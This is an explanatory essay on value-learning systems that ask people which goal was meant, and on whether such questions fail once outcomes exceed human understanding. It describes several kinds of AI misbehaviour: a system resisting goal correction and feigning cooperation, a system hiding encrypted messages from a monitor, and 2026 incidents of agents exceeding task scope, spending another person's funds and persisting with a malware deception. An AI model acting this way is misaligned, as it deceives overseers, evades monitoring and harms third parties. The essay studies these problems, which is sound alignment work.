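# Asking People Which Goal They Meant When the Outcomes Are Beyond Their Understanding

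## What does it mean for a system to ask which goal was meant?

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. People find it very hard to write down what they want precisely enough for a machine to follow literally, but they can usually point to examples. A value-learning system therefore infers a goal from examples of good and bad outcomes. The examples nearly always fit more than one goal, so the system must either guess or ask a person which one was meant. Asking seems safer, but the cases that separate one goal from another may involve plans, technologies or states of the world that the person does not understand, and it is then unclear how much the person's answer can be relied on.

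*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares value learning with teaching a computer to recognise cats. Hardly anyone could write a rule by hand that picks out a cat in a video, but a program can learn to do it from labelled pictures. A value learner learns from labelled outcomes instead. In Soares's simple design, the system builds a world model, the set of things, states and laws it uses to represent the world. It uses the model to predict where each action would lead, rates the predicted outcomes, and carries out the action with the best-rated result. Labelled examples change the ratings. Whether the system does what people meant then depends on whether the learned ratings match the ones they had in mind.

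### The tank classifier

Writers on machine learning have long illustrated the difficulty with a story about an army that wants a program to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph the same wood with and without tanks, and train a neural network (a program that adjusts its internal numbers until it reproduces the labels) to tell the two sets apart. It does so very well, even on photographs the researchers kept out of the training, but it fails on newly taken ones. The researchers had taken one set on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to measure brightness.

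This story is a parable, and its details vary. Soares puts the tanks under cloud. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, puts them in sunshine in *Identifying ambiguous inductions* (2015) and calls the story an old fable. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, has tanks in both sets of photographs, with Soviet ones in the sun and American ones under cloud. Soares and Taylor's group both cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the passage that *Detecting Tanks* (2015) reproduces from that article matches neither version and introduces the episode as a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many variants and concludes that the event probably never happened. The story most likely grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin raised at a conference in the 1960s about some early research. The researchers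 had in fact assembled their photographs in a way that avoided the problem.

This fault does occur. Taylor and colleagues report an example from Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had made microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days. A classifier learned to sort the bugs very accurately by using the size of the bubbles in the slides.

A *goal hypothesis* is a possible account of what the person wants that is consistent with all the examples so far. The tank story contains at least two: "pictures with tanks in them" and "pictures of a certain brightness". Yudkowsky observes that a human looking at the same photographs might notice several concepts that someone could be trying to point at, and ask which one was meant. The human could describe the difference in words, or produce a new picture that fits some of the concepts but not others. A *disambiguation query* is a question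 of this kind, which a system asks a person because two or more goal hypotheses give different answers to it. In the tank story, the system could show a photograph of a tank in weather that had appeared only in the pictures without tanks, and ask whether it counts.

Yudkowsky separates asking which goal was meant from a well-known problem in computer science, in which a learner queries an "oracle", a source of correct labels, to locate the boundary of a concept with as few questions as possible. Suppose the learner has settled on brightness, the simplest concept that fits. It might then refine the boundary by showing the user random fields of pixels at intermediate levels of light. The user, who doesn't understand why it is asking, answers "not a tank" to each of them, and the learner concludes that only very sunny pictures qualify. Every answer was correct, but the learner is still wrong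 about what the user wants. It needed to notice a second plausible idea of what the boundary was meant to separate.

How a program might notice this is an open question, and Yudkowsky's suggestions are tentative. One is to look for features that the approved examples share but the learned concept leaves out. Another is to block the concept already learned and see whether the same data support a substantially different one. A third, called conservative concepts, is to draw a narrower boundary around the approved examples.

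### Why a loosely learned goal leads to extremes

The fault matters more for goals than for photographs, because a system with a goal searches for the outcome that scores highest. Soares illustrates this with a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested training a simple system to recognise positive human emotion from faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system whose actions would lead to a great deal of it. Soares imagines outcomes that differ along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that emit what looks like positive emotion, their average size, and their average moral worth. The goal refers only to the number, and most human experience lies in one small region of this space, where the objects are people about two metres tall who matter morally.

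If a stock of matter M goes into objects that each use an amount s, there can be at most M/s of them, so the number is greatest when s is as small as the recogniser will accept. Soares points out that the smallest things that can imitate the outward signs of emotion have little moral worth. Maximising the first axis therefore pushes the other two to their lowest values, although nobody asked for that. Soares compares this result with the linear programming theorem that a linear function under linear constraints reaches its maximum at a corner of the space of permitted solutions. He offers the theorem as an analogy and does not claim a proof for goals in general. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who remarks that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care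 about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

*Edge instantiation* is the tendency of strong optimisation to satisfy a stated goal with an extreme case that the goal's author would not have wanted. Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, illustrates this with Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard, in which the system fills all the space it can ever reach with molecular smiley faces. The entry distinguishes this from ordinary ambiguity. A system that picked at random among all the things that could count as a smile would occasionally surprise people, but an optimiser systematically selects extreme cases, so it is most likely to produce the odd ones that nobody thought to mention.

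Russell's "often" is a necessary qualification. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that the claim is not obviously true in general. It probably holds when the system maximises some variable and so pushes it to values that would not arise naturally, but it might not hold if the variables need only take plausible values. One possible remedy, then, is to ask only for something ordinary. Arbital's entry describes how this can fail. Suppose a system gets full marks for any cauldron that holds at least four buckets of water, and no extra credit for more. It can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. An ordinary target therefore helps only if the system does not also maximise its chance of hitting it.

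A system doesn't have to be superintelligent to exploit a variable that people left out. Soares cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) had to produce an oscillating circuit. Running on real hardware, it turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. It would have produced an ordinary oscillator in an abstract simulation that included every feature people thought relevant.

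People often respond to such examples by adding rules. They require real humans if the system would build animatronic figures, then forbid drugs if it would drug the humans. Soares answers that each rule blocks one method while the system goes on maximising the same number, so it uses the closest method still allowed, perhaps direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Banning methods does not add the information the goal lacks about what else people care about.

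### Asking about what the examples leave open

Soares describes a sensible-looking training set that contains real cases of happy people, rated high, and real cases of pointless suffering, rated low. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are of great value. To rule this out, someone would have had to include animatronic figures that imitate happiness and rate them low, and he finds it entirely plausible that nobody would think to do so. Training examples that cover every dimension people can think of may still miss one that matters, though a person could add it if the system asked. Soares argues that, to be safe, a value learner must be able to find dimensions that could plausibly be relevant and on which the training data give no information, and must ask its operators about them.

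He then raises a difficulty with his own proposal. A system could spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. The system would have made no logical error, because the examples do not settle whether wind matters. But outcomes differ in countless respects, and the operators have limited patience. It is obvious to a human that brains matter more than wind, but the labels alone do not show this.

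Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from very few examples, or looking for some other compact criterion that picks out the ambiguities worth raising. He also considers a system with a detailed model of human beings. Such a system may already have the data to deduce that people care more about brains than about the breeze, and the problem becomes designing it to use those data in the right way. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page argues that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say when faced with two proposed classifications, so the problem is the system's motivation rather than its ability. The reply there is that a system may still be using induction to learn what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", and cannot treat that as settled each time it meets a simpler ambiguity. The commenter accepts this but adds that easier inferences could still guide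 harder ones if the designers think carefully about the lowest levels. Soares also warns that a system that rates outcomes through a model of its operator may rate highly those actions that make the operator's preferences easier to satisfy. Forbidding it to influence the operator is not a simple solution, because every query influences the operator in some way.

Yudkowsky's aim here is to protect against extremes. He hopes that a good algorithm for spotting ambiguities would help catch edge instantiations, unforeseen maximums (best-scoring solutions that nobody had imagined) and perhaps plain errors of communication. In Hibbard's case, the system might notice before building anything that every smiling thing in its examples was the size of a person and had a brain, while the smiling things it plans to build have neither property. It asks whether size and brains matter, and somebody tells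 it that brains do. Yudkowsky doesn't offer an algorithm that would do this, and he adds that the usual worries about querying users apply. They must, because the system is asking about something its data cannot settle.

### Learners that ask where their hypotheses disagree

Taylor and colleagues use the term inductive ambiguity identification for the technical task of automatically detecting when the examples leave a case open, and querying the user only when necessary. Active learning, the study of programs that choose which examples a person should label, already provides some of the methods. Roughly, an active learner begins with a set of hypotheses and keeps those that make the training data sufficiently likely. If more than one remains, there is still some ambiguity, so the learner looks for a case in their *disagreement region*, where two hypotheses give different verdicts, and asks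 a human to label it. In the version with Soviet tanks in the sun and American tanks under cloud, it might pick a picture of an American tank on a sunny day. The user labels the tank as American, which rules out the brightness hypothesis.

Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that most active learners of this kind either use a very simple class of hypotheses or assume that future cases come from a distribution the learner could already sample during training. Neither approach suits a system that acts in the world, because its own behaviour changes the cases it will meet. For example, once the Soviets learn that a classifier is being used to tell their tanks from American ones, they may start disguising their tanks as American.

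Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set out a stricter standard, KWIK learning, which drops the assumption about future cases. The learner knows a set of inputs X, a set of outputs Y, and a class H of hypotheses, each of them a function from X to Y. The environment picks one hypothesis, h\*, as the true one and does not reveal it. A run then proceeds in rounds:

1. The environment presents an input x, which may be the most awkward one available.
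2. The learner either gives an output or replies "don't know", for which the symbol is ⊥.
3. An output must lie within a tolerance ε of the true value h\*(x). A single output outside the tolerance makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run may not exceed δ.
4. After a ⊥, the learner observes the true output, either exactly or through random noise that averages out.

The total number of ⊥ replies must also stay within a bound B(ε, δ), ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H. Without such a bound, a learner could meet the standard by always replying ⊥.

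When H is finite and the labels are exact, a short procedure meets the definition. The learner keeps a list of all hypotheses that no label has yet contradicted. If they all predict the same answer for an input, the learner gives that answer. If they differ, it replies "don't know", receives the label, and removes every hypothesis that got the case wrong. Each "don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner can give that reply at most |H| − 1 times. With only "tank type" and "brightness" on the list, one question is enough to identify the right hypothesis.

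Li and colleagues illustrate the reduction with a bar that has n regular patrons. One patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is, and there are n(n − 1) ways to assign the two roles. With ten patrons, the owner starts with 90 hypotheses and says "don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who only memorised what happened with each group might have to see all 1,024 possible groups.

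Banning mistakes can force a learner to ask many more questions. For example, a rule might require several yes-or-no features, out of n candidates, to be present together. A learner that may guess can master such a rule with n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). For 40 features, that is on the order of a million questions, far more than Soares's programmers could realistically answer.

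KWIK learning also requires that the true hypothesis be in H. Li and colleagues leave the other case as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, call the restriction a major limitation and study a version that relaxes it. Taylor and colleagues report that in this version the number of labels can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. The restriction matters for a system that is learning a goal. If every hypothesis on its list concerns the number of smiles, they may all rate the molecular faces the same way, and the system will go ahead without asking.

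In Li and colleagues' examples, events supply the correct label. A program learning its way through a network of paths finds out what a path costs by taking it, and the owner of the bar can wait to see whether a fight breaks out. No such event shows whether an outcome is what somebody meant, because that depends on the person. So when Taylor and colleagues apply KWIK learning to the tanks, they have a human provide the correct label after each "don't know". Soares's operators must likewise be able to say whether brains matter, and Yudkowsky's user must be able to tell which concept a new picture belongs to.

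Methods for teaching language models to admit ignorance of facts also need a source of correct answers. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, cite research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a training method that checks a model's responses against a reference answer, which someone had to have before training began. When the model scores zero on a question, the method trains it to give the reference answer followed by a marker for "I don't know".

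A soldier who looks at a bright photograph of an American tank can easily say whose tank it is. If more capable systems come to ask people about outcomes far outside anyone's experience, those people may not be able to answer, and neither the active learner's procedure nor the KWIK protocol includes a step for that case.

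## Why might the questions outgrow people just as the danger rises?

One worry about asking people which goal they meant is that, as systems become more capable, their questions may become unfamiliar to people at about the point where a wrong guess becomes dangerous. Stating this precisely requires three sets of cases.

For two goal hypotheses h₁ and h₂, the disagreement region, D, is every case x for which h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). The *comprehensible set*, U, contains the cases that the person asked can understand well enough to judge correctly. The *available options*, A, are the outcomes that a system is able to find and bring about. A sunny photograph of an American tank lies in both D and U, which is why it makes a good question. The argument that such questions eventually stop working has four premises:

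1. Greater capability gives a system more available options, so A grows.
2. Strong optimisation over A picks options in D, where the goal hypotheses come apart.
3. As A grows, more and more of the options picked in this way lie outside U.
4. A person's answer to a disambiguation query helps to identify the goal only if the case lies in U.

If all four hold, queries fail when they matter most. The most capable systems can do the most damage, and nobody can judge the options they most need to ask about.

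The argument is informal, and some of its premises have much better support than others. Most of its parts come from Arbital's articles on advanced AI, but those articles are mainly about systems that act on a goal they have already learned.

### How more options lead to worse choices

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. A system that gains a new ability can usually still do what it did before, so if A₁ is its set of options at one level of capability and A₂ is the set at a higher level, A₂ contains A₁. The best score it can reach on its learned goal h therefore stays the same or rises, but v, the value people place on the outcome, may fall.

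Arbital's *Context disaster* calls the resulting problem "more options, more problems" and states it semi-formally. Let v be zero if nobody runs the system. Early on, the system chooses from a narrow range of policies the one that does best on its goal, h, and both the programmers and the system expect v to be above zero. Later, the system still has the same goal but chooses the best policy from a wider range, and now the system itself expects v to be below zero.

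These inequalities compare outcomes with people's true values, whether or not anyone could state those values. They don't measure whether people understand the outcomes. A system could go from helpful to harmful through options that even a child would know to reject, so premise 3 needs separate support.

Arbital mentions that a system's range of options can widen when it becomes smarter or when somebody releases it from a constrained environment. Connecting an existing system to the internet, or giving it a bank account, may immediately add dangerous options without adding any that depend on science people don't know.

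Premise 2 rests on edge instantiation, the tendency of strong optimisation to satisfy a goal in an extreme and unwanted way. *Context disaster* treats this as a special case of Goodhart's Curse. When h only approximates v, the option with the highest h tends to be one where h overestimates v.

A simple model shows how this depends on the number of options. Suppose each option's score is h(x) = v(x) + e(x), where v is its true value and e is the error in the learned goal. Suppose also that v and e vary independently across the options, each following a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. On average, error then accounts for half of the winning option's score. The expected error of the winning option is about 1.1 with ten options and about 2.3 with a thousand. Its expected true value rises by the same amount, so people in this model are better off with the wider search.

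So Goodhart's Curse alone does not make the outcome bad. Hibbard's smile example turns out badly because its error isn't random. The smallest and most numerous objects also have the least moral worth, so a search for more smiles pushes v down. Premise 2 is strongest for goals like this, where maximising one variable lowers another that people forgot.

### The air conditioner in the tenth century

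If you asked someone in the tenth century how people might cool their houses a thousand years later, they could understand the problem and offer sensible answers, such as building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the house. But if you showed them a complete blueprint for an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to cool anything, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas or that electricity can drive a compressor. Thinking harder about the blueprint would not help much without these facts about the world.

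*Strong uncontainability* means that a system has strategies of this kind, which people would not recognise as working even if shown them, because they lack the background facts. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* sets the same example in the eleventh century and specifies that nobody runs the machine or explains how it works.

The same article describes a weaker condition, in which people merely fail to predict what a system will do. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well by making those moves. A system doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them, because it may search a part of a complicated domain that people handle badly. For example, nobody expected the circuit in Bird and Layzell's experiment to become a radio, but people could understand it once they saw what it was doing.

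This difference matters for queries because the system shows the person the option, so they don't have to think of it in advance. Surprising options can therefore still lie in U. Only the stronger condition supports premise 3.

There are two main arguments that advanced systems will be strongly uncontainable. The first is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology, for example, is complicated and still largely unknown, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it, so there are probably more to find. The second is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, even though they were the same species as the people who developed them. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the final laws of nature.

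But people know some domains very well. They have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and can trace them to the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no system, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations, is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that allows faster-than-light travel, because such travel would make the absence of signs even harder to explain. And strong uncontainability can't hold in every domain, since even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital adds the caveat that the computer playing the game is part of the real world, so a system that found a way to act outside the game would have far more options than the board allows.

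The arguments from known laws mostly limit what a system can achieve, which removes some options from A but doesn't show that people can judge the rest. A chemist can know all the relevant laws and still be unable to tell from a new compound's formula what it will do to a patient. The historical argument also has a gap, because the blueprint baffles the tenth-century observer only until somebody explains the missing facts. It is an open question whether an advanced system might have strategies that nobody could explain to a person, as nobody can explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. If explanation usually works, U can grow along with A, and premise 3 becomes much weaker.

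The example also concerns a method for reaching an ordinary end. The observer knows whether they want a cool room, even though they can't tell whether the machine would cool one. A disambiguation query asks what the person wants, so a machine they can't understand is a problem only when they must understand it to know what they would be getting.

The system won't necessarily pick an option outside U, even if most available options lie there. Suppose that 99 in every 100 options are incomprehensible and that scores follow the same distribution inside and outside U. The highest-scoring option then has a 99% chance of being incomprehensible. But the two groups may well score differently. Options that draw on unknown science could score higher because they use resources more efficiently. But if the learned goal is a count of something simple, the best way to satisfy it may be simple too.

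Premise 4 follows almost directly from the definition of U, but the system can still learn from an honest "I don't know" that it has reached a case the person cannot judge, even if it doesn't learn which goal they meant. An easier case might also separate the same two hypotheses. The four premises concern the options that optimisation picks, and they do not show that every case in D is equally hard.

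### Two thresholds

The questions will outgrow people just as the danger rises only if two levels of capability are close together. The first, c_h, is the level at which the option that scores highest on the learned goal becomes seriously harmful. The second, c_u, is the level at which the highest-scoring option falls outside U. The premises give no reason to expect these levels to be close, since c_h depends on how the learned goal differs from the intended one and c_u depends on what people know.

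If c_h comes first, there is a range of capability in which the system can do serious harm but people can still judge its options. Asking is useful throughout that range, provided the system asks and acts on the answer. If c_u comes first, people start receiving questions they can't answer while the stakes are still low. That would warn developers, who would have time to look for another method before the danger arrived. Asking will have failed by the time the danger begins only if c_u comes no later than c_h.

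A weaker version of the argument doesn't depend on which threshold comes first. If premise 3 holds, a sufficiently capable system will eventually pass both, and from then on people won't be able to understand its most dangerous options. The questions it asks before then matter a great deal, because a system that has identified the right goal by asking easier questions may not need to ask the harder ones.

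A system may also be able to ask about an option long before it can carry it out. A program that can describe molecular faces could ask about them years before anyone can build one. Such questions let people rule out a goal hypothesis in advance, but only if the system or its designers have thought of the relevant case. *Context disaster* warns that developers may remove every bad optimum they can foresee and still miss others, because they cannot consider every possibility a superintelligence would. An early system's queries have the same limitation, since they can mention only the options it can find.

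### Smiles at three levels of capability

We can use Hibbard's proposal to test the timing claim by considering what a system with two hypotheses about its goal, "people smile" and "people are happy", could do at three levels of capability.

At the lowest level, the system can tell jokes and do its work well. Nearly everything it can do is acceptable under both hypotheses, so very few of its options lie in D. It makes little practical difference which goal the system has learned, and people watching it would see nothing wrong.

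A more capable system could build lifelike model faces that smile, give people heroin, or use steel fingers to stretch their mouths into smiles, to take Arbital's examples. The model faces immediately separate the two hypotheses, because they smile but nobody is happy. Heroin might satisfy a crude definition of happiness as well as producing smiles, so the system would have no reason to ask about it unless it also considered a further hypothesis, such as "people's lives go well". But if it did ask, almost anyone could tell it not to give people heroin.

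At the highest level, the system could fill every galaxy it can reach with molecular smiley faces. People today could not check the engineering, and an expert who saw only the blueprints might not realise what the machinery was for. But one sentence is enough to describe the result: the system would turn all the matter it could get, including people, into tiny faces. Anyone who heard and believed this could reject it.

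The best-known illustration of edge instantiation therefore supports premises 1 and 2 but not premise 3. The harm starts at the middle level and becomes total at the highest, but a person could reject each bad option if the system described the outcome honestly. In this case c_h comes well before c_u, which the system may never reach.

Whether people can answer depends heavily on the goal that the system is trying to learn. In another version of the story, with much the same technology but a slightly different goal, Arbital describes a system that maximises its own definition of happiness. It ends by converting the reachable galaxies into tiny molecular computers that fit the definition using the fewest resources. Arbital says these computers would be too simple to have any experience, and a person who accepted that would easily reject them. But if the system only asked, "Are these computers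 happy?", the person would have to know what makes a physical object conscious, and no one has settled that question.

An early answer also helps more if the system learns from it about more than the single case in the question. In Arbital's story, the programmers discover that the system is tickling people to make them smile, and they stop it from producing that kind of smile in that way. Like the added rules that Soares criticised, this blocks only one method, and the system later turns to heroin. An active learner that asked whether tickling counts, and was told it doesn't, would rule out every hypothesis under which it does. Other wrong hypotheses would remain, perhaps including one under which heroin counts.

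The heroin episode also shows that asking can fail for a reason unrelated to U. The programmers could easily answer a question about heroin, but by that stage the system understands them well enough to know they would object. It avoids heroin for now only because they would change its goal if it tried, and it expects to produce more "happiness" later if they leave the goal alone. Asking helps when a system is unsure of its goal and wants to get it right, but this one has settled on a goal and treats the programmers' objections as an obstacle.

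It would help to know which kind of system one has while the questions are still easy. John Danaher, an academic who writes about the ethics of technology, has put forward what he calls the safety test objection, which holds that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is friendly before anyone releases it. *Context disaster* replies by comparing such tests to repeated draws from a barrel, which provide a statistical guarantee only about that barrel. The draws may still tell us something about a similar barrel, but we need a reason to think the two are alike.

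Yudkowsky adds a comparison with a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't show whether he is honest, since he will hand them over just as an honest person would. Similarly, a system may ask permission to tickle someone because it is uncertain or because it wants to look cooperative. If both kinds of system would ask, asking is hardly evidence either way. Yudkowsky allows that monitoring a system's reasoning might provide better evidence than watching its behaviour.

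### The incidents of 2026

Recent incidents provide some evidence about which threshold comes first. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report that August, OpenAI described this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model spent test cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet without authorisation.

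People could easily have judged these actions, because deciding whether an agent may enter another company's servers or spend a stranger's money requires no unfamiliar science. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026) reports that the model in the cryptocurrency case considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable, because the wallet's recovery phrase was public and the tokens had no real value. In its own account of the incident, OpenAI says that a model can substitute its judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission. The question of permission was within U, but the model answered it without asking the owner.

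The agents in these incidents failed to stay in scope. Those that attacked Hugging Face recognised a limit on their task and crossed it, so the incidents are not clean cases of edge instantiation. They show that unauthorised actions can cause harm while people can still judge those actions, but they don't show where c_h or c_u lies for a system that is sincerely trying to learn a goal.

During a test in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to trick a real software maintainer into accepting malware. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model was very hard to turn away from the attack, even after the company told it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. The role of motivation is clearer in this case because people understood what was happening and gave the model a clear answer,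 which had little effect.

The public record may also make failures that people can understand look more common than they are. Investigators can report only what they notice, so the record would omit any action whose harm nobody recognised. Even in the Hugging Face case, understanding each action was easier than reviewing all of them. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

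## In what ways can an outcome be beyond human comprehension?

A case can lie outside the comprehensible set, U, for several reasons, and what would help depends on the reason. The case may be too long to check, or it may contain a fault that is easier to produce than to detect. The person may lack background facts, or the concepts needed to describe the case. Some matters may be impossible in principle for humans to understand, even with teaching. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same case.

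### Long cases and hidden faults

Suppose a system asks someone to approve a plan with 10,000 steps. The person could easily judge any one step but can't read them all. Wijk and colleagues had much the same problem with the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Spot checks work well if faults are common. If one step in a hundred is bad, a random sample of 300 steps has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But if only one step in the whole plan is bad, the same sample has a 3% chance of including it.

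If the harm lies in single steps, more time or more readers would restore a usable answer. Dividing the plan among readers works less well if the harm comes from a combination of steps. One reader might approve an order for one chemical and another reader an order for a second, when the two are dangerous only in the same room. Someone then has to see both orders or rely on a summary that mentions both.

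A reader can misjudge even a short case if it contains a fault that is hard to find. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human ones. It may be much less intelligent than its readers, but it can copy somebody's novel and disguise the wording with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would then find no match. Readers would easily see the copying if they compared the two books side by side, but they would first have to know which book to compare.

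This reader knows what plagiarism is and whether they want it. If the two goal hypotheses are "a good novel" and "a good new novel", they disagree about the copied manuscript. But if the system shows the reader only the manuscript and asks whether this is what they meant, they may say yes because it looks new. Showing them the original as well would make the question easy to answer.

Taylor and colleagues describe a remedy, suggested by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which the system produces a report along with each action. For a novel, the report could list the works it refers to or copies from. The system would have to learn to give an informative report even when this lowers the novel's score. Nobody knows what form such reports should take in general, because a list of works would reveal plagiarism but not some other offence the designers hadn't considered.

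In a harder example from the same paper, one system draws pictures of cats while a second checks that the first isn't hiding messages to a third in them. The first system could encrypt a message with the third system's public key and put it in the lowest-order bits of the image, which ought to be random. Without the private key, the second system has no effective way to tell the message from noise, even if it is more intelligent than the first. It could still destroy any message, without detecting it, by overwriting those bits with random ones, but only because it already suspects where the message would be.

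### Missing facts

The tenth-century observer of the air conditioner lacked only background facts, so a lesson or a working machine would have helped. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested on a small scale whether people can pick up a useful fact that a machine has found. Each of their 1,155 participants made ten moves at a time through networks whose links were worth between −50 and +400 points. Reaching the best links meant taking early losses, which most participants avoided. They understood gains and losses but didn't know how the networks were arranged.

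The researchers ran 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Half the groups contained only people. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, which practised on 1,000 networks in the time it took people to practise on six. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from.

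Only one of the 600 people in the human-only groups discovered the best strategy unaided. In the mixed groups, people learned it from the machines, and in 9 of the 15 groups it lasted until the final generation, after the machines had gone. In the other six, it spread to the next generation but later died out. In each later generation of the mixed groups, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach, so many could put the strategy into words as well as copy it.

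The scores were an important part of this success. In the first generation that could learn from others, 90% of players in the mixed groups chose to learn from a machine, although nobody told them which players were machines. In Brinkmann and colleagues' accompanying computer simulation, adding machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random. People can often accept a surprising method before they fully understand it if they can see that it gets a result they want. For example, they could accept an air conditioner as soon as the room became cool. But no one can safely test a plan with irreversible effects by trying it, so for the most dangerous options people would have to learn the missing facts in some other way.

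### Diamond without atoms

Sometimes a person lacks a concept needed to understand an outcome, and the system's world model may lack it too. Soares gives an example in which programmers want a system to produce diamond. They describe the world in terms of atoms, and label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that identifies the atoms in the system's world model. Later the system learns better physics, and its world model now contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so every outcome scores zero, including a room full of diamonds.

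This doesn't necessarily make the system stop. Suppose it gives probability p to the new physics and 1 − p to the possibility that atoms are fundamental after all. If n(a) is the number of diamond atoms that action a would produce in a world of fundamental atoms, the expected score of that action is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × n(a).

The first term is zero for every action, so the second alone determines which action ranks highest, even if 1 − p is one in a billion. The system would then choose its actions entirely for their effects in a kind of universe that it is almost certain it isn't in.

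*Ontology identification* is the problem of working out what the terms of a goal refer to after the world model has changed. Here, the system must recognize that nuclei with six protons are what the programmers called carbon atoms. Soares suggests that whenever a system finds a better world model, it might re-examine its training data to work out again what the labels described. He thinks this is promising but needs new ideas, including a better understanding of models that describe the world at several levels. People rarely think about their surroundings atom by atom, and the higher levels seem to matter for stating goals.

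Asking a person could help here if the system used suitable terms. A chemist couldn't interpret a list of particle positions but would immediately agree that a nucleus with six protons is carbon. The new physics also raises the question of whether the number of neutrons matters, which the old model couldn't express. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but a few have eight and are radioactive. The labels refer only to carbon atoms, so they don't show whether a radioactive diamond would count. A programmer who had never heard of neutrons would need an explanation first, but could then answer fairly easily, because radiation affects things that people already care about.

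If a system used physics that no human knows, everyone would be in that programmer's position. It would then matter a great deal whether people can learn concepts that only a machine has.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is convenient for testing this because people have studied it for centuries and machines now play it far better than they do. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached that level by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

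They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and represented it by a vector v. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step t of the better and worse lines, they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

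They wanted a simple feature that was at least as strong throughout the better line as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they wanted a feature that was no stronger throughout the better line.

They then filtered the candidate concepts. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, trained this "student" on example positions, and tested it on new ones. The rule for choosing a student removed 97.6% of the candidates, but since the students were programs, this doesn't show how many of those concepts people could have learned. The researchers also kept only concepts they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

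Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them, so they had to learn from the examples alone. The table shows how many puzzles they solved, counting a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

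| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct solutions out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

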